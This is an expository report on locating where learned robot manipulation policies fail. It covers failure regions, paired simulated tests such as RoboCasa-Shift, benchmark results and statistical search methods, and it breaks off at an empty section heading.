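# Where will this policy fail? Finding the environment settings in which a learned robot controller breaks down

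## What it means to ask where a policy will fail

In robotics, a policy is the controller that maps what a robot observes (camera images, joint positions, sometimes a written instruction) to the actions it takes next. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network to imitate recordings of a person steering the robot. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which researchers build by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it to output robot actions. A learned policy usually works well in its nominal conditions, the ones its makers trained it for and normally test it in. Homes and shops are more difficult. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists open-ended variability, inputs unlike the training data, and errors that compound as the robot acts among the problems a policy faces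 there.

Anyone deciding whether to put a robot in a particular kitchen wants to know beforehand where it will fail. They cannot test every kitchen, so they eventually have to predict failure in one where nobody has run the robot. How much evidence they need for that prediction, and what kind, depends on exactly what they are claiming.

### Settings, episodes and success rates

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a mug. Each attempt is called an episode, or a "rollout" in many papers, and lasts from the first movement until the arm holds the mug or time runs out. An environment factor is anything about the surroundings that can vary between attempts, such as the height of the table, the colour of the lamp or the friction of the mug's glaze. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a factor as a grouping of changes that a person can interpret and that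 affect a task in a common way. It labels factors as visual, semantic or behavioural, and a factor can have more than one label. For example, lowering the table changes both the camera image and how far the arm must reach.

A setting, written θ, assigns one value to each factor under study. *ROBOGATE* (2026) uses eight factors for pick-and-place work, including the object's friction, mass and size, and the number of obstacles. The mug example has one factor, table height, and five settings.

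Even at a fixed height the arm does not do the same thing every time. The mug stands a centimetre further left, the camera image is noisy, and many policies draw their actions partly at random. So each setting has a success rate p(θ), the probability that an episode run there ends in success. Here are the invented rates, with the share of kitchens that have a table of each height:

| Table height | 65 cm | 70 cm | 75 cm (nominal) | 80 cm | 85 cm |
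|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate p(θ) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Share of kitchens | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The failure region is the set of all settings whose success rate lies below some level c:

F(c) = {θ : p(θ) < c}

With c = 0.5, the failure region contains only the 65 cm table. With c = 0.8, it also includes 70 cm and 85 cm. The failure boundary is the edge of the region, where a small change in setting takes the robot from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. For c = 0.5, it lies somewhere between 65 and 70 cm. The tester chooses c, and would presumably choose a higher value for a mug full of hot coffee.

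The tester also has to choose a success test, the rule that decides whether an episode counts as a success. The choice matters because people watching the same episode can disagree about whether it succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them judged the episode a failure and the third judged it a success.

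Simulators judge success by a numerical threshold instead of a human's opinion, so the verdict is repeatable but not necessarily correct. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) measured the margin by which simulated episodes passed or missed the success tests of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. One task is to put two mugs on two plates, and the test requires each mug's centre to lie less than 30 mm horizontally from its plate's centre. The VLA policy π0.5 failed 5 of 50 episodes. All five were within 4 mm of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates, so a more lenient reading of the task raises the policy's success rate from 90% to 100%. The test can also be too lenient. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit let another VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, continue for one second after it had succeeded at the same task, the mugs stayed where they should be for the whole second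 in only 16 of 47 episodes.

So a failure region depends on the policy, the success test and the level c. If relaxing the test by 4 mm moves an edge of the region, the position of that edge was due in good part to the test.

### Five questions about one mug

"Where will it fail?" can stand for several requests, and evidence that satisfies one of them may be useless for another.

The simplest question is how well the arm will do at a given height, and the answer is a single value of p(θ). If nobody can run the arm at 70 cm, someone has to predict the value from other heights. The midpoint between the rates at 65 and 75 cm is 0.575, which is not far from the true 0.65, but only by luck. If the gripper had begun to strike the table's edge at 71 cm, the rate would have dropped sharply there and the midpoint would have been badly wrong.

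Any ranking of which factors hurt a policy most depends on how far the tester changes each one. Suppose that, with the table at 75 cm, replacing a white lamp with a yellow one lowers the success rate from 0.95 to 0.80. That is a larger drop than raising the table by 5 cm causes (to 0.90), but a smaller one than lowering it by 5 cm causes (to 0.65). There is no natural way to decide how many centimetres of table height are equivalent to a given change in lamp colour. Testing each factor separately also doesn't show how the policy performs with a low table and a yellow lamp at the same time.

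With one factor, the boundary consists of points. For c = 0.5, one lies between 65 and 70 cm, and there may be another above 85 cm, beyond the heights in the table. With two factors the boundary is a curve, and with eight it is a seven-dimensional surface, so finding it takes more than running many tests.

A cautious engineer may care less about the whole boundary than about the smallest change that causes failure. Starting from the nominal 75 cm and considering only the five heights, that change is a reduction of 10 cm for c = 0.5 and 5 cm for c = 0.8. With several factors, the engineer again has to decide what counts as small.

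Last comes the overall risk, which needs the bottom row of the table. Multiplying each height's failure rate by its share of kitchens and adding up gives

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 0.18,

so the arm drops or misses the mug in about 18% of attempts. Only 0.04 of that comes from the 65 cm table. More than three quarters of all failures happen outside the failure region for c = 0.5, because the worst table is also the rarest. An engineer who repairs the policy where it performs worst and an engineer who repairs it where most failures occur would start with different tables.

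### What if, and what would have happened

All five questions are about how the policy would perform if a factor were set to a new value. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's terms, these are questions about interventions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) arranges causal questions on three levels and argues that information from one level cannot answer questions on a higher one.

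The lowest level is association, which is what one can learn by watching. Imagine a log of the arm's work in a hundred kitchens, where the low tables happen to be in badly lit rooms. The success rate at low tables in that log mixes the effect of height with the effect of light. The second level is intervention. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y when somebody sets X to x, rather than just observing that X equals x. Lowering the table in one kitchen is an intervention. The success rate p(θ) is on this level because it is the probability of success given do(θ).

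The third level holds counterfactuals. Pearl's expression P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. This is a question about one episode that took place. For example, if the arm failed to pick up a mug from an 85 cm table on Tuesday, the question is whether it would have succeeded on that occasion had the table been 70 cm high and everything else, including chance, stayed the same. I call this a strict counterfactual.

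*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) formally distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals by how each calculation treats chance. Both start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that fix every outcome once the causes and some unobserved random inputs have values. For an intervention, one changes the factor and leaves the random inputs with their ordinary distribution. For a counterfactual, one first infers which random inputs are consistent with what happened, then changes the factor and computes the outcome with those inputs. In the Tuesday example, that would mean working out how the mug stood, how slippery it was and what noise the camera added, then moving the table in the model.

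Success rates do not determine the result. Out of 100 comparable occasions, the arm fails 45 times at 85 cm and 35 times at 70 cm. It may be that every occasion that defeats it at 70 cm also defeats it at 85 cm. In that case the lower table rescues only 10 of the 45 failures, and Tuesday's episode had a 22% chance of ending well. But the two heights may instead go wrong for unrelated reasons, so that no occasion defeats the arm at both. Then the lower table rescues all 45 and the chance is 100%. Both stories fit the rates exactly, and no number of further trials at the two heights would choose between them. (When the rates lie far apart the gap closes: for an episode that failed at 65 cm, the same arithmetic puts the chance of success at 75 cm between 94% and 100%.)

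Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that recorded data on robot actions determine the average effect of switching from one action to another, but not the effect in an individual situation or the probability that the switch does harm. Lally and colleagues address this limitation by computing bounds that hold for every causal model compatible with the data. They add two assumptions, one of which is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case. They report that without such assumptions the bounds tend to be loose and can stretch from 0 to 1.

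A simulator avoids part of this problem because a tester can restore the starting state and the random numbers and run the episode again. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran their 47 successes, the simulator reproduced every recorded state up to the moment of success. On a real robot, someone must first reconstruct the failed episode, which introduces errors.

The literature uses the word "counterfactual" for both kinds of question and for changes to different things. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call an instruction counterfactual when it asks for a different feasible task in a familiar scene, which is a plain what-if query in this report's terms. Yang and colleagues change the robot's or agent's action and ask a strict counterfactual question, as do Lally and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also describe an older method that replaces the whole policy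 inside one inferred scenario. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), the experimenters restore part of the policy's stored memory and check whether the robot still completes the task.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the most orderly account of what one might vary. It concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. The methods it reviews alter features of the situation the agent perceives to find a change that would have made it choose a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic add four more things to vary: the agent's goal, its preference among objectives such as speed and safety, outside events, and expectations such as laws and social conventions. They also consider explanations of a whole plan or policy, as well as of one action. With five things to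 vary and three to explain, there are fifteen combinations. Table height would count as a feature, and a box falling onto the table as an outside event.

In all fifteen, though, the thing to explain is the agent's choice, which doesn't by itself determine whether the mug ends up in the gripper. The arm could choose exactly the same motion at 70 cm and 75 cm but miss the mug at only one of them, so a correct account of what would change its decision may still not be enough to predict the failure.

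### Why an average score is not enough

The five success rates in the table average 0.65. A second policy that succeeds 65% of the time at every height would have the same average, but no failure region at c = 0.5 and therefore no boundary to find. The average alone does not distinguish the two policies. A single benchmark score has the same limitation, because it is an average over the benchmark's tasks and conditions.

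Most published scores come from nominal conditions, where current VLA policies differ little. The nine policies in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) succeed in 93% to 98% of standard LIBERO episodes. *LIBERO-RIG* then keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware set-up, such as the camera position. For the eight policies tested on all four groups of tasks, pooled success fell to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest. No one could have predicted a drop that large from the standard scores, which also can't reliably show which policy will do best when conditions change. Of the six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has the best average in clean conditions but falls to 73.91% under changed ones, where OpenPI scores highest at 85.31% despite ranking below several others in clean conditions. All these figures come from simulation.

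An average over changed conditions can hide where a policy fails. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors and reports an overall success rate of 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. The rate is 93.3% when the background changes, 56.4% when the camera changes and 31.9% when the robot changes. A buyer who plans to repaint the room and a buyer who plans to move the camera should draw opposite conclusions about this policy, and they need the separate rates to do so.

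The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a single task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies fold a T-shirt with a pair of real arms, five times from each of five starting arrangements. Overall, the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but from the other two, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. If the testers had given each policy a different mix of starts, they could easily have concluded that one was much better.

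A policy may also score well without the skill that the score seems to measure. Fang and colleagues removed the written instruction and found that OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of LIBERO episodes, since the task can be guessed from most scenes. When they asked for a different task in the same scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 13.2%, and in 60.9% of those episodes it carried out the original task instead.

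Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, distinguish finding failures from detecting settings that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the policy learned from. Not every unfamiliar input leads to failure, and policies also fail on familiar ones. In the mug example, if all the training took place at 75 cm, an 80 cm table is out-of-distribution, yet the arm still succeeds in 90% of attempts, while one attempt in twenty fails at 75 cm. The high score with altered backgrounds is further evidence, as are experiments with edited camera images, in which unusual inputs often left the policy working. Unfamiliarity is a reason to test a setting, but treating it as a prediction of failure, without measuring the success rate, would rule out many settings where the policy works.

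### What twenty trials can show

So far the rates in the table have been known exactly, because they are invented. A real tester has to estimate them by counting. If the true success rate is p and the tester runs n independent episodes, the observed share of successes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For the 70 cm table with 20 episodes this is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

and a 95% interval reaches about 1.96 times as far in each direction, roughly ±0.21. A tester who observes 13 successes in 20 can say that the true rate probably lies between 0.44 and 0.86. That range includes 0.5, so after twenty episodes it remains open whether the 70 cm table belongs to the failure region at all. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 350 episodes at this one height. Comparisons are harder still: the difference between the rates at 70 and 85 cm is 0.10, and with twenty episodes at each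 its 95% interval is about ±0.30.

A small sample is enough to detect a collapse in performance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had 13 successes in 20 runs from four of the shirt arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, they repeated the same arrangements and got 0 out of 8. If the chance of success were still 65%, eight failures in a row would have a probability of about 0.0002. Even at the low end of the interval, 0.44, the probability would be about 0.01. The eight runs were enough to show that something had changed, but not what, because reorganising a room changes many factors at once.

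The number of episodes needed to test every setting grows quickly with the number of factors. Five values for each of eight factors make 390,625 settings, and running twenty episodes in each takes about 7.8 million episodes. At a minute per episode, one robot arm running continuously would need almost fifteen years, and the failure rate measured in each setting would still be uncertain by up to about plus or minus twenty percentage points.

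## Changing one factor at a time in matched episodes: RoboCasa-Shift

Testing every combination of eight factors would take millions of episodes, so most testers start from the nominal conditions and change one factor at a time. With five values for each factor, that leaves 33 settings to test. The tester then has to decide whether a lower score in a changed setting is due to the change or to chance, since the mug may have happened to stand in more awkward places in that batch of episodes.

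In a matched test, the tester runs each episode twice from the same starting state, once unchanged and once with a single factor shifted. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to long household tasks in a simulated kitchen.

### The same kitchen, run twice

Wang and colleagues began with sixteen tasks from RoboCasa365, a simulator of household manipulation, and a VLA policy called GR00T N1.5. They kept only the tasks in which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 clean episodes, because a low success rate has little room to fall. Four tasks remained: putting a pan and a sponge in the sink and turning on the water, rinsing a sink basin, stacking two bowls in a cabinet, and washing lettuce. Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0, succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 clean attempts at these tasks, so the study tested only GR00T N1.5 on shifted scenes.

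The study shifts four factors, each at three levels of severity. The lights dim to 80%, 60% or 40% of their normal intensity. The external cameras turn by a random angle of up to 2°, 6° or 10°, while the camera on the robot's wrist does not change. The robot's base starts a random distance from its usual spot (standard deviation 2, 5 or 10 cm) and faces a slightly different way. The images from every camera are blurred, more widely at each level.

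Wang and colleagues fixed these levels before running the policy in any shifted scene, after checking only that the simulator could set up and draw the scenes correctly. This prevented them from adjusting the levels to get the drop they wanted. The levels rank severity within each factor but cannot be compared between factors.

The policy attempted each task from 20 starting states, each under one clean and twelve shifted conditions, for a total of 1,040 episodes. Before applying each shift, the experimenters compared a fingerprint of the simulator's state with that of the clean run and found no mismatches.

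### Why pairing gives a sharper answer

Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs. The policy succeeds in 80 of the clean episodes and 60 of the shifted ones. In 25 pairs it succeeds in the clean episode and fails in the shifted one, and in 5 it does the opposite. It succeeds in both episodes of 55 pairs and fails in both episodes of the remaining 15.

Give each pair a score of +1 if the shift turned success into failure, −1 if it turned failure into success, and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. The average score is (25 − 5)/100 = 0.20, which is the drop in success rate. The average squared score is (25 + 5)/100 = 0.30, so the variance of the scores is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26, and the standard error of the drop is

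√(0.26/100) ≈ 0.051.

Had the tester used 100 fresh starting states for the shifted runs, the two samples would have been independent and their variances would simply add:

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.063.

The estimated drop is 0.20 in both cases, but its 95% interval is about ±0.10 with pairs and ±0.12 without them. You would need about 154 independent episodes per condition to match the precision of the 100 pairs.

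Pairing helps because some starting states are easy, or hard, under both conditions. These states add to the variation within each batch, but their effect cancels within a pair. If the two outcomes in a pair were unrelated, the tester would expect 48 double successes instead of 55, and the paired standard error would also be 0.063.

How much pairing helps therefore depends on the shift. When the same formulas are applied to Wang and colleagues' counts, pairing cuts the standard error from 0.070 to 0.045 with the lights at 80%. Without pairing, that reduction would take more than twice as many episodes. Under the heaviest blur, where the policy never succeeds, pairing doesn't reduce the standard error, but a total failure is clear without the extra precision.

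With matched episodes, a tester can also count the failures that a change would have prevented, which can't be worked out from separate success rates. In the mug example, the rates at the two table heights were consistent with very different accounts of which failures the lower table would have prevented. When the external cameras were turned by up to 6°, 21 of GR00T N1.5's 59 clean successes became failures and 6 of its 21 clean failures became successes. These counts are strict counterfactual results, at least inside the simulator.

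### Which shifts caused failures, and at what stage

GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59 of the 80 clean episodes. The table gives its results under each shift. The last column counts the new failures (the clean episode succeeded but the matching shifted one failed) in which the robot did not complete the first stage of the task.

| Shift | Successes out of 80 | Success to failure | Failure to success | New failures before the first milestone |
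|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights at 80% | 58 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Lights at 60% | 61 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Lights at 40% | 57 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Cameras turned up to 2° | 59 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cameras turned up to 6° | 44 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Cameras turned up to 10° | 48 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| Base moved, 2 cm level | 53 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Base moved, 5 cm level | 47 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Base moved, 10 cm level | 38 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
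| Light blur | 44 | 22 | 7 | 8 |
| Medium blur | 18 | 44 | 3 | 26 |
| Heavy blur | 0 | 59 | 0 | 59 |

If the failure region is defined as success rates below 0.5, medium and heavy blur are clearly in it. The largest base shift may not be, because its success rate is 0.475 with a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.58.

Part of blur's effect may come from blurring the wrist camera's images, which the camera shift leaves unchanged. In a *LIBERO-Plus* test, three policies with their external view blacked out still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes by using the wrist camera. When every view was blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

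Wang and colleagues point out that more severe shifts did not always do more harm, citing the camera shifts, where the policy did slightly better at 10° than at 6°. That difference of four episodes out of 80 could easily be chance. Their comparison between tasks is more convincing. At the 10 cm level, moving the base lowered the success rate by 55 percentage points in rinsing the basin and by 5 points in soaking the pan. With 20 pairs per task, those are net losses of eleven episodes and one episode.

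Dimming the lights hardly changed the success rate, but at each level the outcome differed within 12 to 18 of the 80 pairs. Wang and colleagues regard this as sensitivity that the average hides. They are right that the episodes changed, but changes that cancel don't matter to someone who wants to know the success rate in a dim kitchen. Some episodes are also so close to failing that almost any disturbance would change their outcome. Repeating the clean run with different random numbers would help estimate how many, but none of the thirteen conditions does this.

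To find out when the failures happened, the experimenters divided each task into two or three milestones in a fixed order. For the pan task, these are the pan in the sink, the sponge in the sink and the water running. A program checks the simulator's state at every step and records how far the robot gets. As the blur grew heavier, the share of new failures that came before the first milestone rose from 36% to 59% and then to 100%. Under heavy blur the robot fails before it puts the pan in the sink, so making it better at turning on taps would not help.

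The milestones are less informative about smaller shifts. Light blur and a camera turn of up to 6° lowered the success rate by the same amount, 0.188. Wang and colleagues point out that 8 of the 22 failures under blur came early, compared with 4 of 21 under the camera shift, but these counts are too small to establish a difference. They also acknowledge that the first missed milestone may not be where the mistake occurred. A robot might put the pan down too close to the tap and fail only when it has to turn on the water.

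### What the two runs stop sharing

Two matched runs differ only in the changed factor until the policy takes a different action. Suppose dimmer lighting makes the arm reach 5 mm further left. From then on, the camera image differs from the clean one because of both the lighting and the arm's position. The pair still shows the total effect of dimming the lights at the start. But if the arm knocks over a bowl a minute later, comparing the two videos at that moment cannot separate the effect of the light from the effect of what the robot has done since.

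Paired runs can also differ because some policies choose their actions partly at random. GR00T N1.5 generates short sequences of movements from random noise, so two runs from an identical state can diverge even when nothing has been shifted. Wang and colleagues found that the action sequences repeated when both runs used the same random seed but not when the noise was uncontrolled, so they set the same seed at the start of both runs in a pair. Without the shared seed, the average drop would still be correct, but the paired outcomes would have less in common and pairing would improve precision less. Even a shared seed cannot keep luck equal throughout, because noise that produces a good grasp from one arm position may produce a bad one from another.

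Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, used matched starts to test an older VLA policy, OpenVLA, on five tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of longer LIBERO tasks. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle and left everything else in the simulator unchanged. Successes fell from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. The totals don't show how many outcomes changed in each direction, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.049 to 0.076. Even with the larger value, the lower end of the 95% interval for the drop is 25 percentage points. This result applies to this rectangle and these five tasks, and all the runs used a single seed.

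Mahato and Ren also report no failures in 100 episodes with altered colours, although 43 clean episodes had failed from the same starts. If this is right, changing the colours prevented all 43 failures, which is hard to believe. An error in the logs seems more likely, and someone should rerun that condition before relying on the result.

### Larger tests: THE COLOSSEUM, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

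Robotics researchers changed one factor at a time before they began matching episodes. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied 14 factors across 20 simulated tasks. The factors included the colour and size of objects, the lighting, the camera position, friction and mass. They ran 25 episodes for each task and factor but let the objects' positions vary between test sets, so the clean and shifted episodes are independent samples. For a single task, the standard error of the difference in success rate can be as large as 14 percentage points, so a drop of 20 points may be due to chance. For the average difference over all 20 tasks, the standard error is at most about 3 points, which is small enough to rank the most harmful factors.

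In THE COLOSSEUM, Pumacay and colleagues also repeated the shifts with a real arm on four tasks, using printed copies of the objects. They tested one policy trained in simulation and another trained on real demonstrations. Simulated and real success rates were correlated, with an overall R² of 0.614 (1 would be a perfect correlation). R² was highest for table colour, at 0.94, and only about 0.5 for object colour, table texture and camera position. A simulated failure caused by a red tablecloth is therefore better evidence about a real kitchen than one caused by a moved camera. The experimenters could not reproduce object positions exactly on the real table, which is also the main obstacle to running matched episodes outside a simulator.

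*LIBERO-Plus* is much larger, with 10,030 shifted versions of LIBERO tasks. It first ran several policies on 14,000 candidates and discarded those that all or most of the policies solved. This filtering makes the total score hard to compare with a score on the unshifted tasks. For example, when the arm's starting position was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37.2% of episodes before the filtering and 31.9% after it.

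Its best-known finding, from 2025, was that policies broke down when the camera or the arm's starting position changed. In the unfiltered tests, π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting position. Recent policies do far better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a total of 87.8% for a policy that learns to predict the coming scene as well as its own actions, and 85.7% for π0.5. The new policy, trained only on the standard demonstrations, reaches 96.2% with changed starting positions, though changes of viewpoint remain a weakness. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) raised OpenVLA-OFT's total from 69.6% to 74.1% without retraining it, by adding a module that detects failed grasps and corrects the arm. A list of the factors that VLA policies in general cannot handle may therefore be out of date within a year, so a buyer needs results for the particular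 policy on offer.

Matched tasks are just as useful for comparing two policies. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a new policy and its baseline attempted the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With changed cameras, the new policy succeeded in 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded in 9 where the new policy failed, which is clear evidence of an improvement. For a second pair of policies, the counts were 31 and 28. That difference of 3 is smaller than its standard error of nearly 8, so the results don't show that either policy is better.

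The results are much worse when the objects move. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-PRO* that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 never did once it had moved about 0.4. This nearly locates a failure boundary, though only along one factor. Judging from videos, the policies seem to fail because the arm keeps reaching for the place where the object stood in training. It did so even after the experimenters had removed the object. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's internal activations still contained the correct position while its arm went to a remembered one, so the policy's vision may not be what fails.

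Lee and Har's *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports newer figures for π0.5 with moved objects of 43.8%, 21.0% and 32.8% on three groups of tasks, with 500 episodes in each. Zhou and colleagues had measured 38% on the third group, but the difference could be due to chance. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 200 episodes per group and type of shift, so the 95% interval around a rate of 33% is about ±6.5 percentage points, compared with about ±4 for 500 episodes.

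The same policy, π0.5, scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus and between 21% and 44% on these parts of LIBERO-PRO. The versions tested may differ, and the higher figure averages over seven factors while the lower ones cover a single hard one. Still, a buyer who saw only one benchmark would misjudge how well the policy copes with change.

### Factors nobody listed, and factors in combination

In all these tests, someone had to choose the factors beforehand. Wang and colleagues varied light, cameras, base position and blur, so their results don't cover a wet counter or a stiff tap. Automated search can look beyond a short list of named changes, but a matched test is better for confirming a suspected weakness.

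The named factors can also be harmless separately but harmful together, and a policy with this weakness would pass every single-factor test. Real policies do fail more often under combined changes than separate tests would suggest. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of episodes with a changed background and 57.3% with a changed camera. If the two effects were independent, the success rate with both changes would be the product of these rates, about 49%. The measured rate was 37.7%, and the joint rate was below the product for all fifteen pairs of factors tested.

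When Pumacay and colleagues applied all fourteen factors together to a policy called PerAct, its success rate fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. This shows that combinations matter, but not which two or three changes are responsible, and a real kitchen will rarely have all fourteen. Wang and colleagues' four factors, each with one clean and three shifted levels, can be combined in 256 ways. Their experiment covers 13 of these, and at least two factors change together in the other 243.

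## Mapping a failure region in simulation: Part-X and ROBOGATE

Factors combine into far more settings than anyone can run, so a tester has to run some of them and predict which of the others will fail. Simulators make this practical because they can run thousands of episodes overnight without breaking anything, and a program can choose each new setting based on earlier results.

Much of the work on such searches concerns aircraft and cars. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In each, the tester treats the system as a black box, choosing the conditions, running the simulation and checking the outcome without looking inside the controller.

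### Three searches that stop short of a map

Falsification means finding at least one failure. Random testing is enough if failures are common. If they are rare, the search needs guidance, so testers score each episode by how close it came to failing. A widely used score is robustness, the margin by which the episode met the requirement (positive) or missed it (negative). Suppose the arm must lift the mug at least 10 cm above the table within 15 seconds. The robustness is the greatest height the mug reaches in those 15 seconds minus 10 cm, so a mug that gets to 12 cm scores +2 and one that gets to 4 cm scores −6. For a requirement that must hold throughout, such as an aircraft staying above the ground, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. Testers then search for settings that lower the score until it drops below zero.

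Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be hard to minimise because it doesn't always change smoothly. A slightly worse grip on the mug may drop the score from +10 to −10, since the mug either comes up with the gripper or stays on the table. A search that relies on the score falling gradually can't detect that such a failure is near.

Falsification may also find a failure that would never occur in real use, such as one with a table 40 cm high. To find the most likely failure, the tester can change the score. An episode that ends safely keeps its robustness score, but one that ends in failure gets −p(x), where p(x) measures how likely its conditions x are in real use. The most likely failure then has the lowest score. Adaptive stress testing applies this idea to events that unfold during an episode. A separate reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance at every moment, such as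 a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. It earns more reward for a failure if the disturbances that led to it were likely. This suits a car in traffic, but a table's height stays fixed for the whole episode, so it is chosen only once and ordinary optimisation is enough.

The plain way to estimate the probability of failure is to draw conditions as often as they occur in real use and count the failures. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, point out that a failure probability of about one in a billion may require billions of runs. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent on purpose and corrects for this afterwards. The tester draws conditions from a chosen distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and gives each failure the weight p/q. For N runs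 the estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) × (sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that fail).

Here is how it might go with 200 runs of the mug example, most of them at the worse heights.

| Table height | Share of kitchens | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 cm | 0.05 | 40 | 32 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 70 cm | 0.15 | 80 | 28 | 0.375 | 10.5 |
| 75 cm | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 cm | 0.20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
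| 85 cm | 0.10 | 40 | 18 | 0.5 | 9 |

The arm fails in 81 of the 200 runs, but the weighted failures add up to 36.5, which gives the correct overall risk of 36.5/200 ≈ 0.18. The single failure at 75 cm counts five times, so one more or one fewer failure at that height would move the estimate by 0.025. If a program draws the heights at random in these proportions, the standard error is 0.030, slightly larger than the 0.027 from 200 ordinary runs. Importance sampling helps when failures are rare and the tester already knows roughly where they are.

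The estimate is unbiased only if q gives some chance to every condition that can lead to failure. If the tester left out the 85 cm tables, the estimate would settle at about 0.14 no matter how many runs they added. Delecki and colleagues saw this kind of error with a simulated pendulum that can fall to either side. It falls in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. An older method learned to sample falls in only one direction and underestimated the risk by 54% on average. Their own method, which lets the disturbance depend on the pendulum's current position and speed, sampled falls in both directions, and its estimate was 4% too low. They add that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless q is well chosen.

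For the mug, a falsification search would probably end at the 65 cm table, where the arm does worst. The most common failure is at 70 cm, and the overall risk is 0.18. An engineer who knows all three still doesn't know whether a 68 cm table is safe. More falsification might not help because, as Delecki and colleagues note, it tends to converge on a single failure. If the search finds no failures, the tester can't tell whether none exist or the search missed them.

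### Predicting the settings nobody ran

A map needs a prediction for every setting. Testers get one from a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that they fit to the simulated runs and then use in place of the simulator. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at any two settings as correlated, with a correlation that fades as the settings move apart:

corr(x, x′) = exp(−Σ θₗ(xₗ − x′ₗ)²).

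The sum runs over the factors, and a large θₗ means the score changes quickly with factor l. The model uses the tested settings to predict the score at any other setting and to calculate a standard deviation for that prediction.

Suppose scores vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the only setting tested so far scored +4 cm. At another setting whose score has correlation r with the tested one, the predicted score is 4r cm, with a standard deviation of 3√(1 − r²) cm. For a close neighbour with r = 0.9, the prediction is 3.6 cm with a 95% range from 1.0 to 6.2 cm. The whole range is above zero, so the model predicts success. For a more distant setting with r = 0.5, the prediction is 2 cm with a 95% range from −3.1 to 7.1 cm. Success is still more likely there, but the range includes failure, so this setting is more useful to run next.

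A surrogate built to find failures only has to get the sign of the score right, as *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection* (2015) points out. An error of 5 cm can flip the sign where the true margin is 1 cm, but not where it is 20 cm. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) likewise prioritizes classifying failures accurately. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010) derives strategies that choose the next run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the size of the failure region, which mostly means testing where the sign is in doubt.

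### How Part-X divides the space

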